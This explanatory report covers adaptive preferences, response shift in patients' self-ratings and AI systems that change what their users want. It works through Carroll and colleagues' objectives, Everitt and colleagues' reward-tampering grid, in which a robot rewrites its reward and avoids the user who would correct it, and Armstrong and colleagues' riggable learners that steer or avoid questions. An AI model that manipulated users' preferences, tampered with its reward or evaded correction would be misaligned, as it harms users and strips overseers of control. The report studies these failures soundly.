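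Doubting people's preferences because they have adapted can be unfair to those with the fewest options. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) discusses figures from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, that the economist Amartya Sen has used. Only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition. A government that relied on these answers would treat the men first. But if it dismissed the widows' answers, it might seem to regard them as incapable of judging their own lives.

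The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raises a similar objection on behalf of disabled people. Martha Nussbaum argues that everyone is entitled to central opportunities, such as bodily health, and that people's preferences are unreliable when they have learned to live without those opportunities. Barnes thinks this would lead Nussbaum to discount the views of disabled people who value their lives as they are. Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that neither of the main accounts of adaptive preferences supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own well-being.

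*What are Adaptive Preferences?* distinguishes two criticisms of a preference that are easy to confuse. The preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, or only to what others owe that person. A widow who gives her food to her children may be acting rationally, because she cares more about them than about herself or will need their help later. Even so, her contentment does not give others a reason to put widowers ahead of widows.

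The same distinction applies to a user who has come to like a poor service. The user may be right to make the best of it, and critics don't have to call that judgement defective. But the user's contentment doesn't show that the company has done enough, especially if the company caused that contentment.

### What patients' answers measure

Medicine offers evidence about changed standards because researchers repeatedly ask patients about their lives as their health changes. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* reports that patients generally rate their quality of life higher than healthy people who imagine having the same condition. The patients may have adapted and be living better than outsiders expect, or they may be using the rating scale differently.

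In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation and divided it into three parts. Later definitions all draw on theirs, according to *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*. The examples below come from Vanier and colleagues.

| Part | What changes | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
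| Recalibration | The person's internal standard for the scale | After renal colic, the back-pain patient gives the same pain a lower number | Alters only the reading |
| Reprioritisation | How much each part of life matters to the person | After a disabling car crash, relationships matter more than physical functioning | Alters the target too, if the target is life by the person's own priorities |
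| Reconceptualisation | What the person takes the question to be about | After depression, a patient counts exhaustion as part of mental health | The reading now measures a different target |

Reprioritisation is the closest of the three to what this report calls a preference shift. One questionnaire reveals it by asking people to name the five most important areas of their lives, rate each one, and divide 100 points among them by importance. *Response shift masks the treatment impact on patient reported outcomes* gives the score as the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its weight.

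In a simplified example, a patient rates only two areas of life, physical functioning at 30 out of 100 and relationships at 80. With weights of 60 and 40 per cent, the quality-of-life score is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 50. If the weights change to 20 and 80 per cent, the score rises to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 80 = 70, although the patient's physical functioning and relationships are the same as before. Someone who thinks quality of life depends on a person's own priorities will say that it has really improved by 20 points, while someone who measures it by a fixed list of abilities will say that only the score has improved. The statistics can't settle this, because it is the same disagreement as the one between desire theorists and objective list theorists.

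Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, object that the term mixes up measurement error, such as recalibration, with real changes in quality of life, such as adaptation. Vanier and colleagues' definition doesn't count adaptation alone as response shift, but the two are still hard to tell apart in practice. When a person lowers their standard, they may only choose a different number, or their satisfaction itself may change, as with the diner.

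### Asking about the past again

In the then-test, people rate their past again from their present point of view. Vanier and colleagues trace the test to a study by Howard and colleagues of a training programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants said in interviews that the programme had helped, yet they rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards. Howard and colleagues suspected that the programme had taught people to notice their own dogmatism.

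Suppose participants rate their dogmatism at 4 out of 10 before the programme and 5 afterwards. When they are then asked again how dogmatic they were at the start, they answer 7.

| Comparison | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| After minus before | 5 − 4 = +1 | The programme seems to have made them more dogmatic |
| After minus then-test | 5 − 7 = −2 | By their new standard, they have become less dogmatic |
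| Then-test minus before | 7 − 4 = +3 | The estimated effect of the new standard |

The calculation assumes that people think the same way when they answer the two later questions, and that they remember how they used to be. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) checked both assumptions in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* by asking 24 cancer patients to think aloud. The patients answered seven questions before radiotherapy. At the end of treatment, typically about six weeks later, they answered them again and then took the then-test.

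The researchers compared what patients had in mind at each stage, such as the period they were thinking of or the people they compared themselves with. Across 701 comparisons, the thinking behind the final answers differed from the thinking behind the then-test answers in 401 cases and from the thinking behind the original answers in 382. By this measure, the then-test made the answers slightly less comparable, although it was meant to make them more so. Only 60 of 162 then-test answers referred to the same period as the original answer and described it in a similar way. One man, asked about the week before his first interview, described the time before his diagnosis, when he had felt healthy.

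Twenty-four patients are too few to show how large the resulting errors usually are, but other research points to the same weakness. People tend to overrate their past health, according to *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points*, and this would make a treatment look less effective than it was. Other biases can make it look more effective. Sprangers, Sawatzky and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, warn that patients who have put effort into a treatment may exaggerate its benefit, and that people often work out how they used to be from a theory about how they must have changed. A user who believes that an app has helped might therefore remember the time before it as worse than it was.

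These problems affect many studies. *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* found that more than half of the cancer studies it reviewed used the then-test. Sprangers and colleagues add that no existing quantitative method can prove that a change in meaning caused its results, and they recommend using interviews as well. A company that wanted to know how its assistant had changed people would also need to combine measurements with interviews, and would still have to decide which changes counted as improvements.

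### Where the theories give different answers

Some cases can be settled without choosing between theories of well-being. Nobody is better off if they only use the rating scale differently. Someone who asks for help to appreciate difficult music, comes to love it and remains glad gains pleasure, fulfilled desires and an awareness of beauty. The theories differ on people who are content for reasons that look less like a benefit.

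| Change | Hedonism | Sum of satisfied desires | Global preferences | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person rates more generously | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| The person learns to love difficult music, as they had hoped | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| A lie about the fish makes the diner happy | Better, if the lie holds | Depends how much the diner wants the truth | Worse, if the diner cares about honesty in general | Worse in one respect |
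| Parfit's drug | No gain | Better | Worse | No gain |
| The drug with added gladness | Better, if the gladness is pleasant | Better | Better, if the gladness is strong | No clear gain |

Bob, who hated conspiracy content until a system turned him into a conspiracy theorist, belongs with the last row. If he enjoys his new interest and is glad to have it, hedonists and desire theorists have trouble explaining what he has lost, unless it makes him unhappy in other ways or he has a strong desire not to be misled. An objective list theorist can say that he is worse off because he now has false beliefs.

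But suppose the system had turned Bob from a lover of jazz into an equally well-informed and much happier lover of folk music. We could no longer object that he had lost knowledge or beauty, or point to anything the new Bob feels. The only remaining objection to the result is that the old Bob didn't want it, and the strength of that objection depends on how much an earlier self's wishes should count once that self has gone.

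## Which version of the person should the system serve?

Anyone who trains a system that could change Bob's taste from jazz to folk has to decide how much his original wishes count. Training increases a single number, so they must choose whether to base it on the ratings of Bob as he was at the start, as he is at each moment, or as he will be at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find that each either rewards changes people may not want or leaves the system unable to do much.

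### A decision problem with a changeable judge

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a *Markov decision process*. It consists of the situations the world can be in (S), the actions open to the system (A), the chances that an action leads from one situation to another (T), and a reward function (R) that scores each step. The reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues add the set of states the person could reach (Θ) and give each state θ a reward function of its own. They call the result a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, or DR-MDP:

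M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

T now covers the person as well as the world. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the chance that action a, taken in situation s with a person in state θ, leads to situation s′ and a person in state θ′. Every version of the person also has an opinion about every step, including steps a different version would live through. For example, the original Bob can rate the conspiracy videos a converted Bob would watch next year.

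A policy is best according to θ if it earns the highest expected total when R_θ rates every step. If one policy is best according to every state the person could reach, the system can follow it without choosing between those states. If there is no such policy, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*. Bob's problem is ambiguous. The original Bob wants never to see conspiracy content, even if he became a believer. The converted Bob rates each viewing +100 and being left alone −100, so he wants to see it every time.

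The designer must say which version of the person scores each step, even if they treat θ as part of the situation and use a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues also prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent any score for whole histories, by including everything that has happened so far in the situation and giving the system the score at the end. Once the designer has chosen which version does the scoring, standard methods can therefore handle that choice, whatever it is.

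### Eight objectives

In the table, R(t, θ) is the rating a person in state θ gives to step t. The person is in state θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end, and Σ is the sum over all steps. P_noop is the probability of an event if the system does nothing, and P_π is its probability under policy π. EU_θ(π) is the total rating a person in state θ expects to give to policy π. The last column assumes that Bob starts out hating conspiracy content and, unless otherwise noted, that the horizon is at least three steps.

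| Objective | What the system looks for | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Highest Σ R(t, θₜ) | Convert him and keep him converted |
| Final | Highest Σ R(t, θ_H) | Convert him, even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial | Highest Σ R(t, θ₀) | Leave him alone |
| Natural-shift | Highest Σ R(t, θ), averaged over θ with weights P_noop(θₜ = θ) | Leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Highest Σ R(t, θₜ) among policies with P_π(θ₀, θ₁, …) = P_noop(θ₀, θ₁, …) | Leave him alone |
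| Myopic | Highest R(t, θₜ) for the present step only | Leave him alone |
| Privileged | Highest Σ R(t, θ\*) for one chosen state θ\* | Depends on which Bob the designer chooses |
| ParetoUD | A policy with EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ, which no other such policy improves on for one θ without being worse for another | Leave him alone |

The real-time objective is attractive because it lets the person who lives through a moment judge it. But besides converting Bob, it can override a preference that every version of a person shares. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person has two possible states and prefers the system to do nothing in both. In the first state, the person rates inaction 5 and interference 0. In the second, the person rates inaction 25 and interference 20. Interfering puts the person in the second state for the next step. Over three steps, starting in the first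 state, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while interfering twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so the objective favors interfering.

A hedonist could accept this result if the numbers measure happiness, since the second version would then be happier whatever happens. But the second version may only give higher ratings without being happier. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect a preference that every version of the person shares.

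The final objective judges the whole experience by the person's opinion at the end. People often understand an experience better once it is over, but because their earlier opinions don't count, the system may do anything to them as long as they approve afterwards. After three steps, a converted Bob rates his three viewings 300 in total, while a Bob who was left alone rates his three steps 30. A chat assistant trained on ratings of whole conversations would have a similar objective, because users would rate the start of a conversation in the state of mind they were in at the end.

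The natural-shift objective evaluates the system by the preferences Bob would have had at each moment without it. This lets his tastes develop, but gives the system no credit for helping him develop better than he would have alone. The constrained real-time objective uses the preferences Bob actually has at each moment, but allows only policies under which he develops just as he would have without the system. That rules out a good tutor or therapist as well as the conspiracy feed, and in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the best remaining policy is to do nothing.

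The myopic objective removes the reward for slow influence, but it also removes the reward for useful long-term plans, and it still permits clickbait. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube in 2016 chose each video by the watch time it predicted for the whole session. Each choice concerned one video, but the predictions came from sessions in which the same recommender had also picked the later videos. Retraining on new sessions improves the predictions and therefore the choices, which changes the sessions again. If the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle provably ends at the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found. Real platforms change too much for the proof to apply exactly, but a short-horizon objective is still weak evidence that a system behaves myopically.

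With the privileged objective, the designer picks one version of the person to judge everything. Carroll and colleagues count Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" as an example. It would follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The objective works well if the designer picks well, but which version to pick is the moral question the objective was supposed to answer. The designer also can't put Bob into the ideal state and ask him what he wants.

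### Early wishes and Derek the poet

Under the initial objective, a system can stop people from changing when they otherwise would have, and it can change people who would have stayed the same. The objective looks like the safest of the eight because the system gets no reward from Bob's later wants, and so seems to have no incentive to change them.

The first of these failures is called *lock-in*. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes. The system's best policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he happens to lose interest, the system will win him back, even though he now rates each viewing −100. Asking him again from time to time what he likes may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will give the same answers.

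Carroll and colleagues describe a milder case in Overcooked, a video game in which a robot and a human player make soup together. The player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but enjoys onions more with each one they put in a pot. The player doesn't get to find out undisturbed which job they like, whether the robot serves their initial taste or follows the real-time objective. A robot that serves the initial taste has a reason to block the player from ever handling an onion, even when the player's help with onions would raise the team's score. Under the real-time objective, the robot would instead block the plates until the player came to prefer onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate.

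A case adapted from Parfit shows the opposite failure. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, and his AI assistant could persuade him to. But if he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life.

An assistant that serves the initial Derek will persuade him and then urge him to continue. He becomes a man who rates each step of his life −10. If the initial Derek would have rated each of those steps +10, for example, a hundred of them add 1,000 to the assistant's total, while the later Derek would put the total at −1,000. The assistant would still urge him on if he rated each step −1,000, because it doesn't count the later Derek's ratings.

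One could defend the assistant by saying that Derek wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. That is a good reason to help him start, but a much weaker reason to keep him writing once he no longer has the ambition. Carroll and colleagues think it wrong to keep someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal they have given up.

The natural-shift objective doesn't help Derek, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant, so the ambitious Derek remains the judge. The myopic objective also favours persuading him. The final objective leads to a bizarre plan in which the assistant encourages him at every step except the last. The point of stopping must be to let him recover his old ambition in time to approve of the poetry in retrospect. Only the real-time, constrained and ParetoUD objectives reliably leave him alone.

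The cases of Bob and Derek are a problem for any rule that always prefers the earlier self or always prefers the later one. Most people would trust the earlier Bob, who had not yet been drawn into conspiracy theories, but would listen to the later Derek, who has tried being a poet and knows what it is like.

### The same numbers for corruption and growth

Carroll and colleagues give another example with the same mathematics as Bob's. Diana is tired and lies on the couch scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates nudges +100 and being left alone −100. If the nudges stop, she becomes tired again.

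Any formula that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and ratings has to treat Diana and Bob alike, so it can't get Diana off the couch without also converting Bob to conspiracy theories. No single objective of that kind can express the view that the system should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want some rest.

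A fuller model could distinguish the cases by recording that conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, whereas exercise gives Diana more energy. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on leaving out such detail, but doubt that designers could collect everything that matters in practice. A fuller model would also still depend on its designer's judgment, because recording false beliefs will protect Bob only if the designer has decided that they count against a change, however much the person enjoys them.

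DR-MDPs also leave out what people want to want. The ratings apply to actions and situations, but not directly to a change from one θ to another. Even while tired, for example, Diana may wish she liked exercise. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people rate such changes explicitly would bring the model closer to addressing questions of autonomy. The model could then distinguish a Diana who has this wish from a Bob who doesn't, but such wishes can change too, just as Parfit's global preferences can.

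### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, takes into account the judgment of every version of the person that the system could bring about. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if all of these versions rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, the system must pick one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. The idea comes from game theory, where a deal is stable only if none of the parties would do better by walking away.

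ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system could talk Taylor into either career. Each future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, so the problem is ambiguous, but every version agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome. ParetoUD allows the system to push Taylor toward either career but not to do nothing. It also never adds one version's ratings to another's, so the versions don't need to use the same scale.

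The test doesn't determine whether cooking or teaching is better, though, and the versions of a person rarely agree as much as Taylor's do. The original Bob would always rather be left alone than see a conspiracy video, so he vetoes any policy that includes one. The tired Diana vetoes every nudge for the same reason. Doing nothing always passes the test, since it can't be worse than itself, and for Bob and Diana it is the only policy that passes.

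Versions of the person who may never exist also get vetoes, because the test covers every state the system *could* produce, even those it never will. Suppose a clumsy tutor could make a pupil hate mathematics. That version of the pupil would rather have no lessons, and so can veto good lessons from the same tutor. A more capable system can usually produce more versions of a person, so it faces more possible vetoes. ParetoUD could thus forbid a powerful assistant from giving help that it would allow from a weaker one.

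### Doing nothing as a baseline

Three of the objectives (natural-shift, constrained real-time and ParetoUD) refer to what would happen if the system did nothing. Doing nothing is easy to picture for a personal trainer but not for a news feed. Carroll and colleagues list several baselines that researchers have used to measure the influence of social media, including a feed with the newest posts first, another company's recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all.

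The choice of baseline can decide whether a system passes. A user might rate an evening with a ranked feed 6, an evening with a chronological feed 4 and an evening without the platform 7. The ranked feed is then an improvement on the chronological feed but a harm compared with no platform. The Facebook experiments used both of these baselines, and their results on polarisation differed. The studies differed in other ways too, but a company that wanted to report little influence could choose the comparison that showed less.

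When the baseline starts also matters. Suppose a system with the natural-shift objective makes a new plan at every step, each time using as its baseline what would happen if it did nothing from then on. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the system evaluates the present step by his current preferences, which favor another video. It evaluates later steps by the original Bob's preferences, which would have returned if the videos had stopped. Its best plan is to show one more video and then stop. But at the next step Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, so the system makes the same plan again and never stops. Fixing the baseline before Bob first used the system would avoid this, but the longer people use an assistant, the harder it becomes to know what they would have been like without it.

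Even a well-measured baseline has no special moral standing. Without the system, people still form habits they regret and absorb the opinions of advertisers and friends. A therapist who keeps a patient from getting worse has influenced the patient by any of these definitions, and the patient wanted that influence. Carroll and colleagues recognise the risk of privileging inaction, but they keep the baseline because it helps them analyse a system's properties. They advise particular caution about influence when nobody can say what would count as inaction.

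### Weighing the selves against each other

People face the same problem when they change without any AI involved. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child. He values time with friends, which parenthood would reduce, but he has seen new parents come to value time with their child more. The same might happen to him, and he would then be content with a life he now considers worse.

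Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to decide together. He combines the person's current beliefs about what will happen with a weighted average of what those selves value. A blog post, *choosing for changing selves i*, argues on moral grounds that future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and that past selves may have earned some through the sacrifices they made.

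In one of the book's examples, Aneri must choose between joining the police and working in conservation. Police work would frustrate her now because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she would probably come to value conformity in the job, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation does now. Suppose her present self gives conservation 7 and the police 4, and the police officer she would become gives the police 8. If that future self has weight w and her past doesn't count, the police job scores 4(1 − w) + 8w, or 4 + 4w. Conservation scores 7, since it would leave her values as they are. She should join the police only if w is above three quarters.

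An AI system could use the same rule, which would avoid some of the extremes among the eight objectives because no self would have a veto or all the power. But the weights are hard to set. If the original Bob and the converted Bob count equally, a conspiracy video scores an average of (−100 + 100) / 2 = 0 and leaving him alone scores 10, so leaving him alone wins. If each step of his life counts equally instead, and he spends one step as his old self and nine as a conspiracy theorist, the average is (−100 + 9 × 100) / 10 = 80, and converting him wins. Under that second weighting, a system could make conversion the higher-scoring choice by keeping Bob converted for long enough.

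Averaging also requires the two Bobs to use the same scale. One could rescale each self's ratings so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1, but then a self with mild preferences would count as much as one with desperate ones. Carroll and colleagues also object that a person who sets new weights at every decision may keep abandoning plans halfway through. They add that the original Bob may already have considered that he would later be a happy conspiracy theorist when he gave his rating of −100, so giving weight to the later Bob would count the same consideration twice.

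A person's future values are also hard to know. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people in ways they can't grasp beforehand, which leaves them without a rational basis for choosing. An assistant with records from thousands of new parents might predict a person's future ratings better than the person could, but that wouldn't show how much those ratings should count.

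The most serious problem for AI is that the adviser may have produced the values it is weighing. Pettigrew addresses a related problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. One test of a nudge is whether the person approves of it afterwards. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that this test fails when the nudge itself changes what the person values. As Carroll and colleagues describe Pettigrew's replacement, a nudge passes if the person would approve of it both before and after, taking their other selves into account each time. They regard the veto in ParetoUD as a more general form of this test, so the two share a drawback when the earlier and later selves disagree.

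### Assistants in a society whose values move

Lock-in could also matter for whole populations. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal AI assistant. Sixty numbers represented each person's values, 40 for society as a whole and 20 for their local community. At every step, a person's values moved a little at random, a little towards those of their acquaintances, and a little towards the norms that currently worked best in their surroundings. They also moved towards the assistant's model of the person, which was based on the person's past values.

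The researchers call the last of these pulls "alignment strength" and admit that the usage is unusual. It measures how strongly an assistant draws its user back towards their earlier values. For a single user whose surroundings change at a steady speed v, they derive how far the user falls behind:

lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here α is the alignment strength, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its model, and w is how quickly the user learns from their surroundings. With the study's default values (λ = 0.1, w = 0.05) and a speed of 0.002 per step, the lag is 0.04 with no pull from the assistant. It doubles to 0.08 at the default α of 0.1 and reaches 0.24 at an α of 0.5.

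The distance between the user and the assistant's model of them is v / λ, or 0.02, however strong the pull is. So a user who judged the assistant by how well it understood them couldn't tell whether it was holding them back a little or a lot. In the simulation, people relied on assistants whose model fitted them, so their reliance didn't fall as they drifted out of step with society. The user's approval fails as a warning here for much the same reason as in the restaurant, where the diner's standard had changed along with the food.

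Sudden changes in norms made the differences larger. After one extreme shock, a population whose assistants had a pull strength of 0.1 adapted quickly, while one with a strength of 0.5 stayed far from the new norms and kept using its assistants heavily. Recovery was slowest when a strong pull was combined with a slowly updating model. In an extended version where society's norms also respond to what people value, the assistants slow changes in the norms themselves. If norms follow people as quickly as people follow norms, an assistant whose strength equals its updating speed cuts the pace of change from a half to a third of what outside pressures alone would cause.

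Tomašev and colleagues prove that in the steadily changing case any fixed pull towards past values leaves the user worse off, and they compare such a pull to giving no weight to future selves in Pettigrew's scheme. But the proof depends on defining how well off users are by how closely their values match current norms, so anything that holds them back counts as a loss. They acknowledge that norms can also change for the worse, for example when a society erodes human rights, and that attachment to older values might then protect people. The formula for the lag would be the same in both cases, as the mathematics was for Bob and Diana.

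Their proposed remedy has the same gap. An assistant could weaken its influence whenever its user's norms no longer match society's, and in the simulation this let users adapt after a shock. But the assistant would have to measure how far the user was from the right norms, and in the simulation the researchers supply those norms. The results show how the harm from lock-in grows if a change is good, but they don't help determine whether the change is good.

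### Acceptable rather than optimal

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a system serving people who change can have a correct objective, and suggest aiming for acceptable behaviour instead. People manage to help friends, pupils and patients without a theory of which self to serve. Societies also hold elections although no voting method satisfies every reasonable requirement. An assistant might likewise make compromises that most people could accept.

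The suggestion is sensible for the clear cases. A designer doesn't need a complete theory, or a ranking of jazz above folk, to see that a system shouldn't convert Bob or keep Derek at −10 a step. Carroll and colleagues make similar judgements, marking the policies in their examples as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess. They mark converting Bob and pushing Derek into poetry as undesirable. They cautiously approve of leaving Diana on the couch and give nudging her a question mark, adding that readers may disagree.

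The comparison with human helpers is less reassuring than it sounds. A friend who pushes Diana too hard can use only their own powers of persuasion, and will probably notice if she starts avoiding them. A company's system can try thousands of approaches on millions of people and keep whatever scores best, including approaches that fall just short of what its designers thought to forbid. Carroll and colleagues point out that the difficulties they describe arise even for a designer who cares only about users' welfare, while real companies also have commercial reasons to influence people.

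Someone also has to judge what is acceptable. If the judges use the system, the system may change what they find acceptable. Judges who have never used it would avoid this problem, but they would be deciding for Diana whether she should get off the couch, and she might reasonably object that the decision is hers.

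## Can a system be designed to have no reason to change the person?

A designer who can't say whether Diana should get off the couch might settle for a system that gains nothing by changing her, since that avoids having to decide which version of her is better. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes two ways to do this. Designers can remove the incentive, for example by restricting what the system can affect, or they can hide it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of the user's state.

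A recommender or a chat assistant can hardly do its job without affecting its users, so most proposals ensure only that a change in the user can't raise the score used in training. The system may still change users as a side effect.

### Judging the future by today's reward function

Several of these designs began as answers to reward-function tampering, in which a program interferes with the code that computes its reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid on which a robot can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two numbers, a and b, set the reward:

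reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds, so a should be +1 and b should be −1. By mistake, the robot starts with a reward function that favours rocks. A user on one tile of the grid corrects both numbers if the robot steps there. The robot can also flip either number itself by stepping on another tile. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets both numbers to +1, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

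Under *current-reward optimisation*, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, the program scores every possible future by its current reward function. At step k it maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over later steps t, where Sₜ is the situation at step t and Θₖ stands for the values of a and b at step k. An ordinary learner would use Θₜ, the values at step t. The program gains nothing by flipping a number, because it scores later steps with the values from step k, whatever the tiles show by then.

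But tomorrow the program will plan with tomorrow's values, so it might spend an hour pushing rocks into the goal area and the next hour pushing them out again. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways for a program to handle this.

One variant accounts for future changes in its own plans. This gives it a reason to preserve its reward function, because a changed function would lead it to take later actions that score badly under the current one. In the grid, this robot gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the number tiles.

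The other variant ignores such changes and plans as if it would carry out today's plan to the end. It has no reason to flip the numbers or avoid the user, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended. This variant lets people repair a bad reward function, but unlike the preserving variant, it has no reason to protect a good one from accidents. Which variant a designer gets may depend on the learning method. Earlier analyses cited by Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce the ignoring kind.

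The same distinction applies when a person's state θ replaces the two numbers. A music service of the preserving kind would have a reason to keep a jazz lover from discovering folk, because after that it would play folk, which the listener rates poorly today, so this is another case of lock-in. A service of the ignoring kind would neither hold the listener's taste in place nor push it to change. It would leave the original Bob alone, because he now rates every conspiracy video −100, including those he would later enjoy.

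The ignoring variant needs only a present preference, not a permanent "true" one, but it can behave erratically when preferences change. It would persuade the ambitious Derek to write poetry, stop once he disliked the life, and start again if his ambition returned. If Bob had become a conspiracy theorist, for whatever reason, it would keep serving him conspiracy videos.

The proof that the ignoring variant has no incentive to tamper also requires two assumptions. The reward at each moment must depend on the situation and not on the reward function in force at the time, and the reward function must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the program's own actions. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the reward function is not private, a program might alter it to convince others that it will cooperate.

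A person's tastes are not private in this sense, because people act on them. Suppose a service is rewarded for how well each song fits the listener's present taste, and also for hours of use. If folk lovers leave the app running all day, turning a jazz lover into a folk lover raises the total reward, because the extra hours outweigh the songs' lower scores.

### A learner that chooses its own lesson

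A system could instead learn people's preferences while it works. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when a program maximises a reward function while learning what that function is. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, and the first parent the child asks decides which. The child can earn 10 points if the answer is "banker", but only 1 if it is "doctor".

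Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If becoming a banker is easier, a child who maximises reward asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, because the learner can steer it towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy. The process is *unriggable* if the learner's actions don't change the reward function it ends up with on average, across everything that might happen.

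A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. The reward function then depends only on facts outside the learner's control, and the learner's actions merely reveal those facts. In symbols, with R for a reward function and μ for a way the world might be:

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | history), summed over every μ

The learner's past actions and observations appear on the right-hand side only as evidence about which world the learner is in. The same two parents can produce all three kinds of process, depending on what they are likely to say.

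| What the parents will say | Effect of choosing a parent | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | None, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each says either with equal chance, independently | None on average, but it decides the career when they disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | It decides the career | Riggable |

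A game of chess shows why being unriggable isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and the program earns a point if its own colour wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded for a black win when it plays white and for a white win when it plays black. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the program earns its point by losing, which is much easier than winning.

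Riggable processes can waste reward. Suppose asking the mother takes a point off the child's reward in either career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. Yet by either a banker's or a doctor's standards, asking the father would have been better, because it avoids the lost point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can be made to waste reward in this way just by relabelling its reward functions.

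They also trained Q-learning programs on a small grid with the parents on either side, money above and a stethoscope below. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". A program that had asked neither parent counted each career as half right, so it could expect ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by going straight for the money. It learned to do this and never asked. Judged by the answer either parent would have given, it earned −0.1. An assistant that learned its user's wishes this way would have a reason not to ask what the user wanted if the answer was likely to be hard to satisfy.

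### What would have been in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues show that a counterfactual can make any learning process uninfluenceable. A program told to maximise whatever reward function someone puts in an envelope during the next hour could put in its own. Suppose the program is instead told to maximise the function that someone *would have written* if nobody had switched it on. It can still put a note in the envelope, but the note is not evidence of what that person would have written.

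Designers choose a safe default policy, work out which reward function the learning process would have produced under it, and train the program on that function. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so only her answer counted. When both parents would have said "doctor", the counterfactual program fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, the ordinary program asked the father, who was nearer, and averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard. The counterfactual program walked further to ask the mother and averaged 5.0.

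The comparison favors the counterfactual program because the default policy also defined the correct answer. If the default had been to walk to the father, the ordinary program would have looked fine. Likewise, there may be no fact about which ratings are Bob's real ones until somebody chooses a default. The design then serves the Bob who would have existed under that default, much as Carroll and colleagues' natural-shift objective does, and it has the same problem of defining what counts as doing nothing.

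A counterfactual program can also disregard good changes. Everitt and colleagues note that it may ignore a real correction from the user if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. For example, a listener who came to love difficult music through a service's recommendations would keep getting suggestions meant for someone who had never heard such music.

A related design, *direct learning*, doesn't use the default. The program assumes that the person has a fixed intended reward function and treats everything the person says or does as evidence about it. Its only reason to influence that evidence is to make it more informative, but Everitt and colleagues warn that such a program might forcefully interrogate the user. The designer also has to specify how people's behaviour relates to their intended rewards, because the program never observes those rewards and so can't learn the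 relationship from data. If the person's preferences shift, there is no fixed reward function to find, and the program's conclusions depend on how its designer programmed it to interpret conflicting evidence.

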